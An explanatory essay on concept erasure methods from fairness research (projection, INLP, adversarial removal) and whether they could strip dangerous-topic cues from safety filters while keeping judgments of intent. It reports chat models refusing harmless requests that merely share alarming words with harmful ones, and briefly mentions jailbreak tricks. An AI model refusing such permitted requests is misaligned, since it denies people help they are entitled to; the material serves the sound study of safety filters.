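# Erasing dangerous-topic cues from language models while keeping judgments of intent, and what fairness debiasing shows about it

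## Topic, intent and what it means to erase one of them

Concept erasure methods change the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that a chosen attribute no longer shows in them. Researchers developed these methods largely for fairness, where the attribute was usually gender or race. In AI safety, the attribute to erase would be the topic of a request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse many requests whose answers would help someone do harm, but they also refuse some harmless requests that mention poison, weapons or crime. One proposed remedy is to erase the dangerous topic from the model's internal numbers while keeping whatever they hold about the sender's intent. Fairness researchers have tried the same kind of edit since 2016, removing gender while trying to keep information about a person's profession, and their results can inform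 the safety version.

Four requests show what has to come apart.

| | Harmless intent | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous topic** | "Which painkillers are poisonous to dogs?" | "How much painkiller would kill my neighbour's dog?" |
| **Ordinary topic** | "How do I get a wine stain out of a shirt?" | "Write a warm message that will get my grandmother to tell me her bank password." |

A filter that reacts only to topic handles two of these requests correctly. It answers the question about the wine stain and refuses the one about killing a dog. But it also refuses to tell the dog owner which pills to keep on a high shelf, which is a false refusal. It helps with the message to the grandmother because nothing in that request sounds alarming, and this is missed harm. Making the filter stricter about poison fixes neither mistake.

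To test for false refusals, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then edited them as little as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) is paired with "kill a person". They attributed the refusals they saw to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a later test set, describes its safe prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". Later models still have the problem. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended one unrelated alarming word to harmful prompts that eight chat models had been answering. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, although the word didn't change what the sender wanted. Designers of safety filters also try to avoid missing harmful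 requests. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small classifier that sorts requests into safe and unsafe and separately checks for jailbreak strategies, the tricks people use to get a harmful request past a model. One of its rules marks a request unsafe if there is any sign of such a trick, even when the main verdict was safe.

A sentence can contain an alarming word without being about a dangerous topic. "Kill a Python process" is an example, and if a model reads it properly, there is no dangerous topic to erase. The question about dogs really is about poison, which makes it harder for any filter to handle and makes erasure tempting.

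### Vectors, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a representation of every token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1, and most work on erasure assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to one direction or a few.

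The dot product measures how far a representation extends along a direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Take a toy representation with two entries, (5, 0), and let the topic direction be (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so this request has a topic score of 3. To project the topic out, subtract three copies of the direction:

(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

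The topic score of the result is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so the projection has removed the topic. Suppose the first entry was the evidence of intent. The projection has also unintentionally reduced that entry from 5 to 3.2, because the topic direction runs partly along the intent axis. If the topic direction had been (0, 1), at right angles to the intent axis, the entry would have stayed at 5.

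To find out whether an attribute is present in real representations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. A linear probe learns a single direction, takes its dot product with the representation and compares the result with a threshold. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of language models that vary how much computation each token receives, is a typical example. It used a separate linear probe at each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the highest AUROC mentioned is 0.946, at layer 16. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The layer 16 probe therefore ranks about 95% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

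Erasure aims to make a probe for the unwanted attribute do no better than guessing. The usual standard is linear guardedness, which holds when no linear probe predicts the attribute better than a constant guess that ignores the input. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this holds exactly when the average representation of examples with the attribute equals the average of those without it. A linear score averaged over a group is the score of the group's average vector, so if the two averages are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups. Under any convex penalty for errors, which includes the standard ones, a probe then does no better than if every example sat at the common average, where it could only make a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear probe can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

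The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that on some axis half the requests about poison sit at −1 and half at +1, while all other requests sit at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe on that axis is useless, but a probe that first squares the number identifies the topic perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of erasure in image representations, that a fully fitted linear probe scores 0.5 by construction on the data used to compute the erasure, so that score is no evidence about new examples.

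### A thousand requests

An invented set of 1,000 requests makes the later arguments easier to check.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous topic** | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| **Ordinary topic** | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| **Total** | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The proportion of requests that seek harm is 0.50 on a dangerous topic and 0.05 on other topics. The difference, 0.45, is the association between topic and intent, which He and colleagues write as β. It would be 0 if topic carried no information about intent, and 1 if every request on a dangerous topic sought harm and no other request did.

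The filter that reacts only to topic refuses 400 requests here. It catches 200 of the 230 harmful ones, misses 30, and refuses 200 from people who meant no harm, so it makes 230 mistakes. A filter that refuses nothing also makes 230 mistakes, all of them missed harm. Both filters have the same error total, which is one reason to report false refusals and missed harm separately.

AUROC makes the topic filter look better at detecting harmful intent than it is. Topic alone reaches about 0.80 on these requests, so a probe could score fairly well without learning anything about intent. *SafeDepth* reports 0.946, which is well above that, but how much of it reflects intent depends on how strongly topic and harm were correlated in the prompts.

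The association also tilts the estimated topic direction towards intent. Suppose that a model stores the two attributes on separate axes, so that each request is a pair (intent, topic), with 1 for harmful or dangerous and 0 otherwise. The average request on a dangerous topic is then (0.50, 1), the average of the others is (0.05, 0), and the difference is (0.45, 1). An engineer who follows a standard recipe and uses this difference as the topic direction gets a direction that leans towards intent by β. Better measurement does not remove the tilt, because linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so a linear edit has to reduce this same difference to zero. The tilt arises even though the model stores topic and intent separately, because harmful intent is more common in requests on dangerous topics.

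### What carries over from fairness

The safety proposal has the same mathematical form as a problem in fairness. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe a classifier that screens CVs. The engineer wants to remove gender from the representation of each CV and still predict the applicant's profession. In the safety proposal, a request takes the place of the CV, its topic the place of gender, and harmful intent the place of profession. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender naively can make profession harder to predict, for the same reason that the difference of averages above pointed partly towards intent.

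Topic erasure differs most from fairness debiasing in the reason for removing the attribute. An employer shouldn't hold an applicant's gender against her even where it predicts something, and she didn't choose it in order to apply. The sender of a request does choose its topic, and the topic is often good evidence. In the invented data, learning that a request concerns a dangerous subject raises the chance of harm from 23% to 50%, and a careful human reader would use that information.

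Topic also affects how much harm a request could do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, states that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they can do little damage. A filter with no access to the topic cannot be stricter about nerve agents than about shoplifting. CV screening has no equivalent problem, which suggests that erasing topic perfectly would impair a safety system's decisions more than erasing gender perfectly would impair an employer's.

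Erasing topic can make sense because topic is crude evidence of intent, and the text often contains better evidence. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but to decline if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. The topic is the same in both requests, so the added clause determines the answer. A filter that gave this clause the right weight would gain little from also treating knives as a dangerous topic. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid misreading requests as harmful because of "superficial features". The case for erasure is strongest where the text shows intent separately from topic.

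The labels also differ, because a person's profession is a matter of record while intent is a judgment. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a model sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the prompt alone. They report that intent can be subjective and that their classifier tended to call arguably dual-use prompts malicious. An eraser fitted to protect labels like these also protects the labeller's habits, so if the labeller reacted to topic, the preserved "intent" will include some topic information.

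### When two people send the same words

Anthropic asks the reader to imagine 1,000 users who all send the same question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, but a few may mean harm. Suppose that 20 do, and that everything else the model receives is also the same for every user. The model's representations are then identical, and any edit changes them all in the same way, so no projection can separate the 20 from the other 980. A filter that answers everyone is wrong about 20 people, and one that refuses everyone is wrong about 980.

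This limit applies to linear and nonlinear methods alike, however good the probe is, because erasure can only remove information. At best, it stops a later classifier from relying on the wrong part of the available information.

Earlier messages or a stated reason may distinguish two senders whose last sentences match, which an edit can't do. Anthropic notes that Claude typically can't verify such reasons, but that they still make a benign or malicious reading more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. Because the sender's private aim can't be known, "harmful intent" has to mean what a reader could reasonably conclude from the text and its context. The 230 harmful requests in the table are harmful in this sense.

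Yuan and colleagues describe the reverse of the case with identical messages. Two prompts ask for the same technical information, one in neutral terms and one in slightly more suspicious terms. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other, so anyone who learns the neutral phrasing can get the information. They responded by training the model on whether its answer is safe to give, rather than making intent the deciding question. This is an alternative to erasure for addressing the same problem.

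### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Remove the topic and keep the intent" can mean at least three things, and a method can achieve one without achieving the others.

**Global erasure** means that nobody can read the topic from the representation. To test for it, one pools all 1,000 requests and trains a probe to pick out the 400 on a dangerous topic. The corresponding requirement for decisions is what fairness researchers call demographic parity, which means that the filter refuses the same share of requests in both groups. This is an odd requirement here, because a filter that judged intent perfectly would fail it. That filter would refuse 200 of the 400 requests on dangerous topics (50%) and 30 of the other 600 (5%).

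**Conditional erasure** means that nobody can read the topic from the representation among requests of equal intent. The probe has to separate the 200 harmless requests about dangerous subjects from the other 570 harmless ones, and then do the same by topic within the 230 harmful requests. For decisions, this becomes equalized odds, which means that the filter refuses the same share of harmless requests whatever the topic, and likewise for harmful ones. The flawless filter meets this condition. Anyone who knows a request's intent can already guess its topic with an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2, or 0.725 in the invented data, without seeing a representation. Conditional erasure allows this inference, which He and colleagues distinguish from leakage proper. Only what the representation adds within a group of equal intent counts against the eraser. He and colleagues also prove, in work on chest X-rays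 discussed later, that no edit can achieve the linear versions of global and conditional erasure together when β is not zero and a linear trace of the wanted signal survives.

**An invariant decision** by the filter stays the same when the topic of a request changes and everything else is left as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write this as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the decision and X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute, here the topic, had the value z. The topic may remain fully readable inside the model, as long as the decision doesn't depend on it. A chatbot needs that information, because it can hardly say which painkillers poison dogs if its representation no longer contains the concept of poison. Global erasure therefore makes sense in a copy of the representation that feeds a separate filter,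 but it would ruin the answer if applied to the representation the model uses to answer.

In practice, information can be readable from a model's representations without determining its output. Of 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth*, 62 already had a positive danger score at layer 20 of the model but still led to a harmful answer. Likewise, detecting topic in a representation with a probe does not show that topic causes a refusal.

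Matching refusal rates don't establish invariance either. A filter might refuse one in ten harmless requests about poison, all bluntly worded, and one in ten about cooking, all politely worded. The rates match, but changing only the topic would flip many of its decisions. Veitch and colleagues point out that ordinary data can't show whether a model is invariant, because nobody observes the same text with only that attribute changed. In a film review, one can at least swap one actor's name for another. But in the request about the neighbour's dog, the word "kill" conveys both the dangerous topic and the intent, and it is hard to see how a rewrite could change one and keep the other.

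According to Veitch and colleagues, what ordinary data can show about whether a decision is invariant depends on the causal structure. An invariant decision satisfies equalized odds when the label shapes the text, as a viewer's rating of a film shapes the review. It satisfies demographic parity when the text produces the label, as the wording of a product review earns it votes for helpfulness, and a hidden common cause links label and attribute without any selection of the data. Requests fit both descriptions, because the sender's aim shapes the words, but the intent labels in a safety dataset come from somebody who read the words afterwards. Neither causal diagram has an arrow from the label to the attribute, yet intent can determine topic, as when someone asks about poison because they want to poison a dog. So the theory doesn't establish which kind of erasure would bring a safety filter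 closer to an invariant decision. Conditional erasure looks like the better fit, since it at least permits a flawless filter, but it requires topic and intent labels for the same requests, while global erasure requires only topic labels.

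## The gender direction in word embeddings

The best-known early attempt at concept erasure was simpler than either global or conditional erasure. Its designers found a single direction for gender, without training a probe, and removed it from a word embedding, a table that gives each word a vector. A program learns the table from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The vectors are static, meaning that "kill" has the same vector in "kill a process" and "kill a person". Current language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, so the figures below are historical and provide little evidence of how much of an erased concept a chat model would leak.

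*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors capture relations between words. For example, man − woman is close to king − queen. But the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

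### Finding the direction and deleting it

To find a direction for gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have uses besides marking gender, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They scaled it to length 1 and used it as the gender direction g.

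Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first neutralises every word that is not gendered by definition. It projects out g and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Words such as "mother" and "queen" keep their gender because it is part of what they mean. The researchers used dictionary definitions to list 218 such words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

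The second step equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the component of each vector outside g with the pair's average, then places the two words symmetrically on either side along g. The two vectors now differ only along g, and a neutral word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so it is equally far from both. As a side effect, "grandfather" loses its separate meaning in "grandfather a regulation".

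The edit worked by the researchers' own measures. They generated 150 analogies to "she is to he" before and after the edit and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The share that a majority called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality moved by at most 0.4 points, so the edit seemed to have removed gender and kept the other information in the embedding.

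Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to control where gender went during training. They started from GloVe, an algorithm that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together, and reserved the last coordinate of each vector for gender. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary error. J_D falls as words that are male by definition move away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate, which is reserved for gender. J_E penalises neutral words for any component along a gender direction in the other coordinates, and the program re-estimates that direction from word pairs at the start of each pass through the data. The weights λ_d and λ_e were both 0.8. The resulting vectors are called GN-GloVe, and a user who wants vectors without gender can drop the last coordinate.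 The average size of an occupation's projection on the gender direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing.

### Recovering gender from the other words

Both teams defined bias as projection on a gender direction and showed that this projection had shrunk. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked whether gender could still be recovered from the rest of the vector. They removed inherently gendered words from the vocabulary and labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection on he − she in the original vectors. Then they tried to predict these labels from the edited vectors.

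In one test, they used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without seeing their labels, to split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters, then checked how well the clusters matched gender. In another, they trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine) on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also measured the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original bias, first over the vocabulary and then over a list of professions.

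| Test | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (1,000 words) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy (4,000 new words) | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows. The classifier result is more worrying for anyone who builds on these vectors, because a program can learn the pattern from some words and apply it to words outside its training data. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat, and a linear rule is enough to recover gender for 92.5% of the clustered words.

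These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so recovery would probably be worse for a typical word. The GN-GloVe figures are less certain, because Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they dropped the reserved coordinate first. Zhao and colleagues found that this coordinate also held stereotypes about words such as "doctor" and "housekeeper", so keeping it would make recovery easier. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, repeated the cluster test with a version of hard debiasing. The match fell from 99.4% to 88.9%, a similar drop, though the vectors were trained on only one short book.

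### Why one direction makes so little difference

The similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of a part along g and a part from all other directions. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.50 and each has a component of 0.3 along g (invented figures). The gender part contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Deleting it leaves 0.41, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 raises the similarity to 0.45. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she" but is still almost as close to "receptionist" as before.

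For most words the change is smaller still. Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute component of 0.08 along the gender direction. If two occupations each have a component of that size, it contributes only about 0.006 to their similarity. Removing it therefore leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged, and words with the same stereotype stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

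The ten pairs also supply the wrong contrast, because they fix the direction in which "she" differs from "he", while the recovery tests depend on how "nurse", "receptionist" and "caregiver" differ from "captain" and "architect". Linear guardedness would require these two groups of words to have the same average in every direction. Hard debiasing makes their averages equal along g and leaves the other 299 dimensions unchanged. Later linear methods, including LEACE, guarantee equal averages in every direction on the data used to fit them.

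Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) also found gender spread over multiple dimensions in a newer kind of model. For *Is She Even Relevant?*, they trained a Dutch version of BERT, which computes a word's vector from the sentence it appears in. They recount an earlier argument that gender occupies hundreds of directions. That argument led to methods that repeat the projection many times.

### What the method did achieve

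Hard debiasing did what it was designed to do, and even Gonen and Goldberg call it a perfect solution to removing the gender direction from words that are not gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who designed the method, also described "indirect bias", in which two neutral words are similar because both are associated with the same gender. They attributed 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist" to gender. After the edit, "infielder" replaced "receptionist" among the five occupations closest to the softball end of a softball–football axis. This is compatible with the clusters because softball and receptionist have little in common apart from gender, while nurse and receptionist share much more. But Bolukbasi and colleagues offered the example as a promising sign and didn't measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

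*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that, for embeddings such as GloVe, projection can be equivalent to training on text with no bias between the chosen word pairs. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly. It also requires deleting every direction spanned by the pair differences, without changing vector lengths beforehand, whereas hard debiasing deleted one direction and began with vectors scaled to length 1. The proof covers only the chosen pairs, so vectors that are unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still be biased between "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why the clusters survived.

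A further defence is that recoverable gender need not lead to unfair decisions. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", the pronoun refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype, whereas changing "he" to "she" goes against it. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher on stereotyped sentences than on the others. Hard debiasing cut the gap to 15.7, and GN-GloVe cut it to 20.5, or 16.1 without the reserved coordinate. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. An edit can therefore roughly halve a bias in a program's decisions while leaving most of the gender information recoverable.

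The geometry of an embedding is a poor guide to whether a program that uses it will discriminate. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared geometric measures of bias with bias in applications across hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the words used in both kinds of test and found the geometric measures reliable in some settings but not others. Whether clusters survive debiasing therefore doesn't establish whether a program will discriminate.

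Gender information that remains in debiased word vectors could bring bias back if somebody trains a new classifier on them. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, found this effect in a newer model that predicts occupations from biographies. They measured the correlation between the share of women in each profession and the model's accuracy gap between women and men in that profession. Training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, although gender remained easy to extract from the model's internal representations. When they retrained only the final layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

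### A deleted "poison" direction

None of these experiments involved dangerous topics, so what follows is an inference. If an engineer built a poison direction from words such as "poison", "toxic" and "venom" and deleted it from every word vector, the vectors for "milligrams", "overdose", "vomiting" and "antidote" would each change slightly. They would still lie close to one another because the words occur in the same kinds of text, so a filter could learn to recognise the topic from them.

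Erasing a topic from word embeddings may leave more of it recoverable than erasing gender did. Embeddings record which words appear near each other, and a topic consists largely of such words. *Tired of Topic Models?* (Sia, Dalmia and Mielke, 2020) recovered topics from news articles and online discussions by clustering word vectors, and could discard about 80% of the dimensions without making the topics less coherent. The support is only indirect, because the study kept the directions with the most variation and did not try to delete any one topic. Still, it suggests that topics are part of the broad layout of the space, which projecting out a single direction hardly changes.

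How much meaning remains after cues are removed will vary with the text. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced every explicitly male word in 8,992 letters for medical residency applicants with its female counterpart. A classifier's score at telling men's letters from women's (macro F1, which weights both groups equally) fell from 0.999 to 0.577. Guessing gives about 0.5, so pronouns and titles had carried nearly all the information about gender. A letter can still describe a doctor's work without that information, but a question about poisoning a dog loses most of its meaning when every word connected with poison is removed.

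Training a safety filter to predict harm from edited vectors would also encourage it to reconstruct the topic from any remaining cues, because topic is evidence of intent. The filter could learn to use those cues because, like the retrained layer in the occupation model, it is trained after the edit.

The engineer could also delete the neighbouring terms. That would reduce the leakage, but it would also remove some evidence of intent. "Undetectable" and "lethal dose", for example, belong to the topic of poison but also help to distinguish the neighbour from the dog owner. Alexander and colleagues had the same problem in their letters, where words such as "humanitarian" hinted that the applicant was a woman. They warn that neutralising such cues would also hide applicants' good qualities.

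## Repeated projection and adversarial training

Deleting one direction left most of the gender information in word vectors, so researchers tried two more thorough approaches. One deletes directions one at a time until a trained classifier, called a probe, can no longer predict the attribute. The other trains the model itself to produce representations from which a probe cannot predict the attribute. Both rely on the probe to locate the attribute, and many of their problems come from the probe.

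### Iterative nullspace projection

The first approach is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the representations. The probe learns a direction w, which one scales to length 1.
2. Project that direction out of every representation x: x ← x − (x·w)w.
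3. Train a new probe on the edited representations. It has to find a different direction, because nothing is left along the old one.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common value.

Each projection moves every representation into the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that have no component along the probe's direction. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions.

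Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. It also removed the gender clusters that had survived hard debiasing. Learning the directions from data removed more gender information than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and professions kept most of their gendered neighbours (the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734).

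To build a fairer classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP to the last layer of a trained network, then retrain the final linear step on the edited vectors. In each round, they train the probe on examples from a single randomly chosen task class, such as nurses. This pushes the method towards conditional erasure, because the probe has to separate male nurses from female nurses and can't rely on differences between nurses and surgeons.

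They tested this version on tweets labelled with their sentiment and their author's race, which an earlier project had inferred from wording and location. They varied the share of positive tweets that came from Black authors. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier recognised a given sentiment.

| Share of positive tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
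|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Making the classifier fair required losing some accuracy. Before erasure, accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because race became a better predictor of sentiment, and a classifier without race loses that gain. But in the last two rows, accuracy fell to about ten points below the 76% reached when race carried no information about sentiment. INLP therefore seems to have removed evidence of sentiment as well.

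### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal changes the model during training. An encoder turns the text into a representation, one classifier predicts the task label from it, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its own error, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the task error while increasing the adversary's:

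encoder's objective = task error − λ × adversary's error

Adversarial training is usually implemented with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the encoder is updated to make the attribute harder for the adversary to read.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an encoder's output still contains an attribute when the adversary can predict it no better than chance. They trained encoders on tweets to predict sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, with race, gender or age as the protected attribute. The data were balanced so that the task label did not help predict the attribute. In every setting, the adversary's accuracy ended near chance (50%). They then froze the encoder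 and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output, using the same architecture and training data as the adversary.

| Task and protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

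Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and very little about gender. The remaining leaks are modest, but the adversary's score did not show them. On tweets not used in training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

Larger adversaries and different values of λ helped only in some settings. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment model to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate, every larger single adversary left more race information than the standard one.

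The gap probably arises because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary at each step of training, while an attacker can be trained at length on a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets whose author's race the attackers consistently identified contained rarer words. They suggest that these words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group.

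### Why the probe tilts

INLP and adversarial removal both assume that a classifier trained to predict a concept will use the features of that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail even in conditions that should suit the probe. Their lemma assumes the following:

- The representation is fixed and divides cleanly into features of the concept and features of the task.
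- The concept's own features are enough for a linear probe to label every example correctly.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of that ideal probe, the task features also separate the two values of the concept.
- The representations are centred on zero, and training picks the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the task features. This widens its margin but doesn't improve its accuracy, since the ideal probe already makes no mistakes. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, approaches the widest-margin boundary when trained long enough on separable data.

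Kumar and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a two-dimensional picture, with one axis for profession and one for gender. In an example with six invented people, doctors are at 1 on the profession axis and nurses are at −1, while men have positive values on the gender axis and women have negative ones.

| Person | Position (profession, gender) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
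| Male doctor B | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Female doctor | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female nurse A | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse B | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A probe for gender could use the gender axis alone, (0, 1). It would label all six people correctly, and the two nearest to its boundary, male doctor A and female nurse A, would be 1 unit away. These two also differ in profession, so tilting the probe towards profession moves both further from the boundary. The direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights profession and gender equally, gives the widest margin, 1.41.

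INLP now projects out this tilted direction. Suppose a fair classifier used only the profession axis and labelled people with positive values as doctors. Before the edit, it classified everyone correctly. Afterwards, it still labels the female doctor correctly, but it labels male doctor B as a nurse and cannot classify male doctor A. The edit was meant to remove gender, but it has made the classifier's decisions depend on gender. The women now lie further towards the doctors' side on average, so a second round would project out that direction too and move all six people to (0, 0).

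Training each probe within one profession, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, would prevent the tilt here. All three doctors have the same profession value, so a probe can't use it to tell the men from the woman. But real doctors differ in many features related to their profession, and sentiment accuracy in the tweet experiment fell despite this precaution.

In a safety filter, the direction found by a probe for dangerous topics would tilt towards harmful intent if the requests near the probe's boundary were mostly harmful ones about mildly dangerous subjects and harmless ones about ordinary subjects. Projecting out that direction would then mix topic into the part of the representation that the filter uses to judge intent.

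### Erasing a concept that the classifier never used

Kumar and colleagues then tested erasure on task classifiers trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words. The concept could not help these classifiers with the task, so a good eraser should not change their performance.

The experiments used three real tasks and an artificial one. In the first, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase is the presence of words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. The other two real tasks use tweets. In one, the classifier predicts mentions and the concept is gender, and in the other it predicts sentiment and the concept is race. In the artificial task, the classifier detects number words and the concept is the length of the text.

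For each task, they varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data given to INLP. An agreement of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always match. In the invented set of 1,000 requests, topic and intent agree in 770 cases, so their agreement is 0.77.

On the negation task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of agreement above 0.5. On both Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial task, the classifier also ended up guessing randomly, and it got there faster when the correlation was stronger.

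An engineer would presumably stop before that point, for example when task accuracy first falls. The artificial task shows that this is risky. In that task, the researchers could change a text's length and measure how far the classifier's predicted probability moved. At an agreement of 0.8, the classifier's sensitivity to length was about 25% when its accuracy first fell, so stopping there would have left a classifier that relied on length, the concept being removed, more than the original did.

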